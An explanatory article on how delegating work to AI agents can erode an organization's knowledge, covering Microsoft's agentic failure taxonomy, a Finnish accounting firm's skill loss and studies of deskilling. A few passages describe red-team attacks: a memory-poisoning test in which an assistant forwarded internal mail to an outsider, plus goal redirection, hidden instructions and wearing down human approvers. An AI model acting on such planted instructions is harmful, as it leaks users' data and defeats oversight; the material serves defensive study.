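# Organizational knowledge loss from delegating work to AI agents

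## What did Microsoft mean by organizational knowledge loss?

Organizational knowledge loss is the loss of an organization's ability to do, check or explain work because it has delegated that work to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, with limited human direction at each step. For example, an agent might read an invoice, post it to the ledger and schedule the payment. The term comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists organizational knowledge loss as one of the ways agents fail.

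In Microsoft's example, an organization delegates its bookkeeping to an agentic system, meaning one agent or several working together. The company that supplies the system goes out of business, and the organization loses access. Nobody there knows how to produce the accounts or how the agents produced them, so the staff cannot rebuild the process by hand or in another system.

### How Microsoft made the taxonomy

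The catalogue came from a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering exercise in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. Microsoft described three sources for it when it announced the whitepaper. The Red Team catalogued failures from its tests of Microsoft's own agents, which included deliberate attempts to make systems fail. Other groups in the company, including Microsoft Research and the Office of Responsible AI, vetted and refined the list. The team also interviewed outside practitioners who build agents. Bryan and colleagues considered designs that researchers were still working on as well, so the taxonomy includes both observed and expected failures, without marking which are which.

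Microsoft classified each of the 27 failure modes as either security or safety, and as either novel or existing. A security failure compromises a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, as when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure concerns the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, for instance by giving one group of people worse service. Novel failures are unique to agents and have not appeared in other generative AI. Existing failures, such as bias, also occur in other generative AI but matter more once a system can act. Microsoft classified organizational knowledge loss as a novel safety failure, along with only three others: harmful content in the messages agents send each other, unequal treatment of users whose interests an agent has to balance, and agents that put their objective ahead of people's safety.

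### The entry, field by field

Bryan and colleagues call organizational knowledge loss a subset of overreliance. They write that an organization that gives agents significant powers could see "a breakdown in knowledge or relationships" as agents come to deal directly with other agents. They think this is especially likely where agents take over key activities, such as attending meetings.

The bookkeeping scenario is only about knowledge, but the word "relationships" points to a second kind of loss. A finance manager who meets the company's auditor every quarter learns things that never reach the minutes, such as which figures the auditor distrusts and whom to call when a payment goes missing. If agents attend for both sides, the minutes may be perfect, but the two people remain strangers. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) gives a philosophical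 account of what would be lost. It argues that people maintain trust and responsibility by making requests and promises, assessing each other's work, repairing breakdowns and holding one another to account. On this view, an AI system that handles scheduling, management and communication removes the occasions for doing these things, and people may lose the habit. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument gives one reason why a meeting might be worth more to an organization than the information exchanged in it.

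Bryan and colleagues say the loss could cause a long-term decline in the organization's ability to operate and make it less resilient when technology fails. They add that concern about the failure could lead to vendor lock-in, where an organization can't leave a supplier without a large cost or disruption. The ability to operate includes more than doing routine work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing staff with AI, includes diagnosing new kinds of failure, knowing a system's history and training successors among an organization's capabilities. A finance department can close its books every month for years without needing any of these, then need all of them in the week its supplier fails.

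The entry lists two effects, "knowledge loss" and "incorrect decision-making". The whitepaper defines both terms for use across all its failures, and the definitions fit this one rather badly. It defines knowledge loss as happening to a user, organization or society "due to the agent's failure", but in the bookkeeping scenario the agents may have done their job well until the supplier closed. Their success made it unnecessary for anyone else to know how to do it. The whitepaper also attributes incorrect decision-making to flaws in the agentic system's information or reasoning, but the problem here would be a person who can no longer judge what the system proposes.

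Bryan and colleagues also discuss organizational knowledge loss in their entry on insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent. This failure occurs when an agent asks a user to approve an action but leaves out information the user needs, such as the recipients and contents of an email it wants to send. They note that organizational knowledge loss makes this worse, because users may be unable to consent meaningfully even when they have the required information. This is arguably the whitepaper's most important point about knowledge loss, because human approval is a safeguard against many of the other 26 failures. A manager who has never closed a set of books can approve a revaluation of the company's stock with every figure on the screen and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

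The entry applies the risk to systems that give agents significant autonomy. Later work gives some reason to think this is too narrow. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if agents entered 2,078 job tasks from a US government database of occupations. Of these scenarios, 21.3% concerned "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills or of their capacity for oversight. The agent was assisting a worker in 97% of the capability erosion scenarios and had taken over the task completely in only 3%. Because a model generated the scenarios, these figures don't show how often such problems occur, although 45 workers who each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation found them plausible (4.03 out of 5 on average). The disagreement with Microsoft may also be smaller than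 it looks, because when an agent does the whole task, the scenario includes no worker whose skill could decline, and any remaining loss belongs to the organization.

### Terms for a person, a firm and a society

Several related terms describe similar losses, and they differ mainly in who loses what. One is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has seemed reliable. For example, if an agent reconciles a company's bank accounts and an accountant reviews the results, she may begin to skim them after some months without an error. She can go back to checking carefully at any time because she still knows how to reconcile an account.

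A worker who leaves a task to an agent for several years may lose the ability to do it herself. This decline of a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling, or skill erosion in some papers. Never-skilling is when a trainee who joins after the agent's arrival fails to acquire the skill, because the agent does the work he would have learned from. Complacency can contribute to both, because workers who stop checking the agent's work lose a form of practice. Of the 1,782 scenarios of capability erosion that La Malfa and colleagues collected, 1,420 involved workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces.

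Organizational knowledge loss happens to the firm as a whole, and its size is not the sum of its members' individual losses. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on earlier organizational research to distinguish knowledge that members share, knowledge divided among members, and knowledge embedded in routines and artifacts. A firm can therefore lose the ability to keep its books when its accountants retire and nobody replaces them, even though no individual has lost any skill. It can also keep that ability while most of its staff lose skill, as long as a few people stay in practice and the procedures still work.

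Written procedures alone are unlikely to be enough, because some of what the accountants know is tacit knowledge, know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully write down. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper about decisions in manufacturing, divides an organization's knowledge among tacit expertise, software systems and manual documents. Delegating work to agents increases the share held in software. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* points out that the collective knowledge of a group of agents lies in prompts, logs and databases rather than in social practice. If an outside supplier hosts these, they can disappear along with the supplier.

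Overreliance means depending on an AI system more than is justified by its reliability or by the harm that losing it would cause. It can lead to any of the losses above. Vendor lock-in means that an organization has difficulty leaving a supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the two can combine, so that an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

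Enfeeblement is this loss at the scale of a society, where humanity depends on AI so heavily that it can no longer run or redirect its own affairs. Rousse credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who feared that people would gradually lose the know-how needed to maintain their civilization. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that automating organizations amplifies individual weakness into the helplessness of a society. Knowledge loss in one organization is still very different from enfeeblement, because a company that has forgotten how to keep its books can hire an accountant as long as somebody else is still training accountants.

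### Difficulties with the entry

Microsoft classes the failure as novel, but also as a subset of overreliance, a problem that was studied before the agent era. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, dates from 2022. A subset can be new where the larger set is old, but the "novel" label suits the half of the entry about relationships much better than the half about knowledge. The breakdown of relationships as agents meet other agents does seem to require agents. The bookkeeping scenario doesn't, because an outsourced payroll service could leave a company equally helpless, and at least one accounting firm has lost a skill to conventional software.

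The term "overreliance" is also a problem. Microsoft's guidance for product builders, *Overreliance on AI* (which has the same title as the review), defines it as users accepting incorrect or incomplete AI outputs. But every statement the bookkeeping agents produced could have been correct, and then nobody would have overrelied on them in this sense. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a wider definition that covers reliance on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, including inappropriate delegation of decisions. That is closer, but it still depends on what the model can do. An agent could keep perfect books and still be a poor choice to depend on if its supplier is unstable and no one else understands the process. The entry is a subset of overreliance only if the definition counts the harm from losing the system as well as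 the errors the system makes.

Bryan and colleagues write in the whitepaper that *concern* about the failure could lead to lock-in, which is an odd causal order. In their own scenario, dependence causes the lock-in. The organization cannot move its bookkeeping to another system because the knowledge has already gone, and this would be true even if no one had ever worried about it. Concern may then deepen the lock-in, because managers who suspect that nobody in the organization could redo the work will be afraid to change suppliers.

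A more serious limitation is that Bryan and colleagues report no case in which any of this has happened. They offer only one hypothetical scenario, so the entry is a prediction. By contrast, they tested memory poisoning, another failure in the catalogue, by building an email assistant and planting an instruction in its memory through an ordinary-looking email. The assistant then forwarded internal messages to an outsider in 4 of 10 trials, and more than 80% of the time once the researchers had told it to consult its memory before replying. The lack of recorded cases of organizational knowledge loss is weak evidence against it. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, incident databases contain only harms that someone observed and reported, and a skill that fades over years produces no such event.

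The whitepaper also offers little remedy. Microsoft advertised mitigations for each category of harm, but the document organizes them by area: agent identity, memory protection, control over the order of an agent's actions, isolation from its surroundings, interface design, logging, and defenses against instructions hidden in outside content. None of these is aimed at preserving human skill, though logging comes closest. In another of the whitepaper's scenarios, an organization cannot explain in court how its agents set employees' annual rewards because the system kept no record. A log would largely solve that problem. In the bookkeeping case, the organization would also need to hold its own copy of the log and employ someone who could use it to rebuild a working process.

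### The revision of June 2026

Microsoft revised the taxonomy a little over a year later. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the announcement of version 2.0, the company described the original as "largely forward-looking" and the revision as the product of twelve months of attacks on working agents. It added seven failure modes, and all seven concern security:

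- tampering with the plugins and tool descriptions that agents take from third parties
- redirection of an agent's goal by instructions that look like part of its task
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- material planted early in a session to bias later steps
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's internal design

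The new mitigations also concern security. Microsoft wrote that its findings had confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, but the announcement does not mention organizational knowledge loss, so it does not show whether that entry was among them or whether its wording has changed. Attack exercises would be a poor way to test for knowledge loss. A red team can find out in an afternoon whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, but finding out whether a finance department has forgotten how to do its work would require taking the agents away and watching the staff try to work without them.

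The failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, the bypass of human approval, bears indirectly on the entry. They achieved it in part by wearing reviewers down with requests until they consented, which can happen even to an expert whose skills are intact. Microsoft's proposed fixes include breaking compound actions into separate approvals and summarizing each request from the agent's actual tool calls, so that reviewers see what they are agreeing to. These measures depend on reviewers being able to recognize a bad request once it is clearly presented, and the 2025 entry warned that an organization could lose that ability.

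## How can an organization lose a skill while its work goes well?

The closest documented case to Microsoft's bookkeeping scenario involves ordinary accounting software. A Finnish firm relied on the software for years, stopped using it, and then found that its accountants could no longer do the work themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first reported the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and gave a fuller account, with a causal model, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They call the firm AccComp and give its staff invented names. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books of outside clients, including energy companies with a lot of plant and machinery.

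The researchers discovered the loss by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at AccComp about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers went back several times, the last in 2020, and also spoke to two managers at the software's supplier and an official of the national accounting association. In total, they held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the evidence is mostly what they remembered. Their memories are consistent with one another and with the errors found in clients' accounts.

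### Seven years with the software

The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. Finnish companies can depreciate an asset differently in their accounts and on their tax returns. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in the first year's accounts but €25,000 for tax. Its accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learn mainly by doing it, and much of their knowledge is tacit.

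AccComp's accountants did most of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialized program. (According to the 2018 paper, the program had been in use for over a decade, but the later paper dates it to 2008.) The accountants entered each asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the depreciation and produced the reports, including one that looked exactly like the tax office's form.

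The accountants gradually stopped thinking about how the program reached its figures. They also lost interest in changes to the tax rules, because the supplier built each change into the program. They began sending off reports without examining them, even though they were legally responsible for them. Before 2008 the tax office had often written to them about errors and unclear items, and they had learned a little about the rules from each query. Then the queries nearly stopped. When one did arrive, the program supplied an answer, and an accountant called Mary remembered simply pasting it into her reply.

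In 2015 AccComp's management withdrew the program to put all its accounting on one system. The managers didn't realize how much the old program had been doing. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. They had asked for some features to be carried over, but the managers ignored some of the requests, and the accountants couldn't describe everything they needed because they didn't know everything the program did. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the planners decided to leave out, which was the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

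Nobody then did the allocation by hand, because nobody knew it had to be done. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The timing is uncertain. One accountant thought it had taken a year to notice the problem, and the 2018 paper says the allocations were missing for two years. AccComp had to bring in consultants from its former supplier to trace the differences and correct the reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

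The missing step is the most worrying part of this case because an accountant can look up how to do something she has forgotten, but has no reason to look up a step she has never heard of. The loss also affected the choice of a replacement system, since AccComp no longer knew enough to specify what the new system should do.

### Why the safeguards failed

AccComp had taken seemingly sensible precautions. The program had a help key that showed the steps behind a figure. The supplier provided a clear manual and ran training. AccComp also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the rest of the team what they had learned.

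The accountants rarely used the help key, which explained where a figure came from, because they had no reason to ask while the figures were right. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have increased reliance on the program, because knowing they were there was reassuring. The internal training was little more effective. Amy, one of the other accountants, recalled tuning out because the program would deal with the changes anyway. The firm encouraged these accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and never assessed their skills.

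This left most of the expertise with the key user, who disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards. The decision therefore created the firm's need for an expert and also caused it to lose the one it had.

Some people at AccComp still understood fixed assets. Carol, who ran the unit, was highly proficient, and John, the team leader, had known the work well when he introduced the program. Neither anticipated the problem. Carol was surprised that an accountant, when asked where the numbers in a tax report came from, would answer that they came from the program's report. Skilled people can notice that others are losing their skills only if they are close enough to the work.

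### The accountant who forgot and the one who never learned

Sue had worked at AccComp for 15 years and had handled fixed assets before the program arrived, so hers is a case of deskilling. Amy joined around the time the program arrived. The 2018 paper says she had never done the work without it, while the 2023 paper says she had experience with standard cases but not with harder ones. Either way, hers is largely a case of never-skilling.

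While the program was running, nobody could see the difference between Sue and Amy, because both sent in correct reports. But Sue had old knowledge to recover, while Amy had to learn much of the work for the first time. This difference would matter more over time. Once most employees like Sue have retired, a firm has to teach the work to people like Amy, and it may have nobody left who can.

### How reliance feeds on itself

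Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that management theorists call "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy for a problem undermines a slower and better one. Drinking coffee instead of sleeping enough is an example. AccComp's problem was that fixed-asset accounting was laborious. The accountants could make it less so by getting better at it, which took years of attention, or by giving it to the program, which helped at once. The trouble came from a loop that the quick remedy set going:

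1. The accountants rely on the program, and their work becomes easier.
2. Nothing goes wrong, so they become complacent.
3. They pay less attention to the program's steps, the tax rules and the finished reports.
4. Without that attention, their skill declines.
5. The task becomes harder to do by hand, which makes them more reliant on the program.

Managers were part of a similar loop. The program freed the accountants' time, so the unit got more done with the same people. The managers saw this benefit and no harm, so they had no business case for making anyone maintain a skill the unit didn't seem to need. Without pressure from their managers, the accountants became even less attentive.

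The model is persuasive but has weaknesses. It uses a single variable, the burden of the task, for both the effort the accountants felt while they had the program, which was low, and the effort they would have needed without it, which was rising unnoticed. The model also has no numerical values, so it can't predict how long a skill will last. The researchers built it from the same interviews it explains, then showed it to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it relevant and recognized much of it from their own work. Their response is some evidence that the problem isn't unique to AccComp, but it doesn't test the causal claims.

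A simpler explanation is that AccComp managed the change of systems badly. A firm that replaces a program without first listing what it does will probably lose some of its functions, however skilled the staff. Bad planning may well explain why the allocation step disappeared, but it doesn't explain why experienced accountants didn't notice it was gone or why they needed outside help to fix the problem.

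### Recovery

The accountants could still open the old program offline and look at past client records. They copied its report forms into spreadsheets and worked out some of its logic by comparing its old figures with their own calculations. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on chamber of commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. It paid the former supplier's consultants to handle the hardest cases. The accountants wrote new manuals as they went along, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

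John called the recovery period "excruciating", and Sue found that fixed assets, previously a sideline, now took up most of her time. AccComp still tried to add automation to the new system for the repetitive parts of the work. Carol wanted the team to try solving its own problems before turning to the team leader.

Buying the program may not have been a mistake. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wondered in 2018 how much these skills were worth if accounting was going to be automated anyway. The accountants' manager valued the regained know-how but thought that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. Seven years of saved labor might have been worth two bad years, but neither paper gives the figures needed to tell. AccComp was lucky, though, that its supplier was still in business. In Microsoft's scenario the supplier has closed, so there would be no consultants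 to call, and the old program might be unavailable.

### Earlier research on lost skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 25 years before AccComp bought its program. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch get out of practice. They also find it harder to recall what they know about the process, because recall depends on how often they use the knowledge. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people don't understand or remember much of it without practical exercises. This describes Amy in her training sessions well.

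Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Sue and Amy are an office example of this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. AccComp's managers understandably drew the opposite conclusion from seven years without trouble.

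Office workers may have more time than chemical plant operators to recover from a lost skill, but their errors can also take longer to show. Bainbridge worried most about operators who must act within minutes, and noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. AccComp's accountants had months, and they did recover. Problems in a badly controlled plant soon become obvious, while AccComp's error stayed in the accounts for months. Managers also can't count on workers to defend their own skills. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless management was present, but AccComp's accountants pleaded to have their automation back.

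Research on organizational forgetting asks how quickly a whole organization loses what it has learned. Production usually gets cheaper as an organization makes more of something, and economists often use total past output as a measure of its knowledge. If organizations forget, recent output should count for more than old output. A simple way to write this is

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t),

where K is the stock of knowledge, q is output in the current period, and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one period to the next. When λ is 1, nothing is forgotten.

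Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards of the Second World War and concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data from the National Archives, accounted for changes in what the yards were building, and found much less forgetting, possibly none. This is a reason not to assume that organizations in general forget fast. It is less relevant to AccComp, because people in the shipyards kept building ships. AccComp kept producing reports while its accountants got less and less practice, so the firm would have looked more experienced every year if judged by its total output.

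Some forgetting is harmless or even useful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* separates accidental from intentional forgetting, and the loss of established knowledge from the loss of new knowledge. Sue's rusty skills and the tax changes that the team never absorbed after 2008 were both accidental losses, the first of established knowledge and the second of new knowledge. A firm might reasonably choose to let an obsolete skill go, but AccComp never made that choice, and its accountants remained legally responsible for the reports.

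### What carries over to AI agents

AccComp's program followed fixed rules, so applying the case to agents requires inference. The findings about complacency should apply to any agent that is reliable enough. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work that agents do while a human monitors them. An agent that makes an obvious mistake every week might preserve its users' skills better than AccComp's program did, because they would have to keep correcting it. That protection would fade as agents improved. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider skill loss more troubling when the automation is an AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. They also point out that experts may refuse to rely on a system that can't provide explanations, which would slow the loss.

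Taking work back from an agent could be considerably harder than taking it back from AccComp's program. The program applied set methods, so the accountants could infer some of its rules from its old reports. An agent deciding whether a new factory roof is a repair or a fixed asset would make a judgment, perhaps relying on an email in the client's file, and it might judge a similar case differently next month. The accountants could see from its past decisions what it tended to do, but not why. A model update could also change its decisions when the law hasn't changed, and last year's records would then describe a procedure the agent no longer follows. And if the agent settles queries directly with a client's agent, no employee need read the exchange, whereas Mary at least saw the tax office's letters, even if she pasted in the replies.

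Agents can also take over much more of the work. AccComp's accountants lost one task but kept doing the rest of their jobs, so they had general accounting knowledge to build on when they had to relearn it. The staff in Microsoft's scenario have handed over all the bookkeeping and would have much less knowledge to build on.

The best counterargument is that agents may be easier to replace than specialized software. A capable agent from another supplier could read the tax law and the old accounts and continue the work. It might also point out a missing allocation, which AccComp's spreadsheets could not do. The organization would then depend less on a particular supplier, but no less on agents, and someone would still have to judge whether the new agent was doing the work correctly.

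Agents can also write records as they work, including the reasons for each decision and a manual for whoever takes over. These records would help an organization recover a lost skill, provided the stated reasons were the real ones. AccComp's accountants got a lot of use out of their old program's manual, which had been available for years, but they studied it only after the program was gone.

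## Do AI tools and agents weaken the skills of the people who use them?

AccComp's accountants discovered what they had forgotten only after their software was gone. Researchers have since tested for this more deliberately by taking AI tools away and measuring how well people work without them. People often learn a new skill less well if an AI system gives them the answers. It is much less clear whether experienced workers lose skills they already have, because the few existing studies disagree. Almost all of this research is about chatbots and tools that mark up images, so applying it to agents requires some inference.

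### Experienced doctors without their AI tool

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge their performance partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

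That is a large drop for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The patients changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. They adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

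In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed unaided a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. Randomized trials, however, have generally found that such systems raise detection, by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, but the later group included more men, who tend to have more.

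Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They were still using the system on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without it. That would be closer to automation complacency than to deskilling. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use AI may shift their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters.

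Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The first and last of these were about the same once the researchers had allowed for differences between the doctors. Between the periods before and after AI use, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

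Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final test. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation harder to accept. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre where half the rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland. Their unaided detection rate did not decline over three years, and the doctors who had started with high rates improved.

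Neither study settles the matter. The number of advanced adenomas that the Polish doctors found per examination hardly changed, so whatever they missed was probably less advanced and often small. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it may have missed a similar loss. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, as could three years of ordinary improvement in Japan. The Japanese team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods to allow definitive conclusions. Sánchez (2026) similarly concluded in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is.

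The doctors in all three studies also kept holding the instrument and looking at the screen, while AccComp's accountants stopped doing their task altogether for seven years. So if doctors keep their skills after some months of working beside an AI tool, that is only weak evidence that workers would keep theirs after handing a whole task to an agent.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Experiments on learning have a stronger design because the researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

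The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer would most need to check an AI system's work. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who coded by hand made more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing those errors.

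None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so this measures failure to learn a skill rather than loss of one. The quiz also came right after the task, so it can't show how much either group would have remembered a month later.

The averages conceal big differences in how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
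|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

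The seven engineers who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as the control group and were slightly quicker. Those who had the assistant write everything were the fastest but learned little, so a manager who looked only at speed would have preferred them. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, acknowledged in its summary of the trial that the patterns don't show that one way of using AI caused better learning than another. Curious engineers might ask more questions and also learn more from any task.

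*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some of them working with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them.

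In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test given before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%) and more skipping in the AI group.

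In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, which had no chatbot. Asking for hints may not be the reason for the difference. Participants who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89%, far more than the control group, and ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the earlier test. The same could be true of the engineers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant for explanations.

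Adults also don't lose the ability to add fractions in 15 minutes, so Liu and colleagues mostly measured missed practice and a reduced willingness to persist. Participants had little reason to keep trying, unlike an accountant with a tax deadline, because they had been told that wrong answers carried no penalty. They were tested immediately after losing access to the AI, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

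School and university studies cover longer periods. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without a chatbot. A more tutor-like version that gave guidance did less harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse in later tests. These results make it less likely that the short experiments measured only brief annoyance at losing a chatbot.

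### When people keep what they learned

Customer service provides the best counter-evidence. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied support staff who used an assistant that suggested replies to customers. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved by 15% on average. Staff also seem to have learned from it. During technical outages, those who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement was larger for those who had followed its suggestions closely.

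The difference from the classroom may be partly because support staff read each suggestion and decided whether to send it. Customers also ask the same questions repeatedly, so staff who have seen a good answer to a billing question can use it the next day. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a participant who typed "answer?" got a number that didn't help with the next fraction problem. The outages also tested something different from the colonoscopy studies, because many support staff were new and had a lot to learn, while the Polish doctors had decades of experience and more skill to lose.

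Sometimes people neither gain nor lose skills by using AI. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science tasks with AI but could not do them once it was gone. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. This may be fine for the consultants, who are no worse off than before, but their firm could be in trouble if it has promised clients data science and employs nobody who can do it without AI.

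These results suggest that the effect on skill depends more on which part of the work people still do than on whether they use AI. A support worker who chooses among suggested replies keeps practising judgment, while an engineer who pastes in finished code practises very little. If so, employers have more reason to worry about agents than about chatbots, because an agent can finish a task without showing anyone the steps. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments used an agent.

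### What is known about agents and firms

The research on agents consists mainly of forecasts and opinions. La Malfa and colleagues generated the risk scenarios described earlier by giving GPT-4o mini descriptions of job tasks. They asked the model to consider technical failures, how workers interact with agents, and wider effects on organizations and society. The prompt also included a description of their framework, which mentions overreliance. This may have made the model more likely to write about workers losing their skills, which would inflate the share of scenarios on capability erosion.

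La Malfa and colleagues added 222 real workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a test of working agents when they built their list of risk categories, but their percentages come from the generated scenarios alone. The model rated 79% of the capability erosion scenarios as "limited" in severity and almost none as critical. The researchers read this as a sign that the loss would be gradual, but it could equally reflect how a language model tends to describe skill loss.

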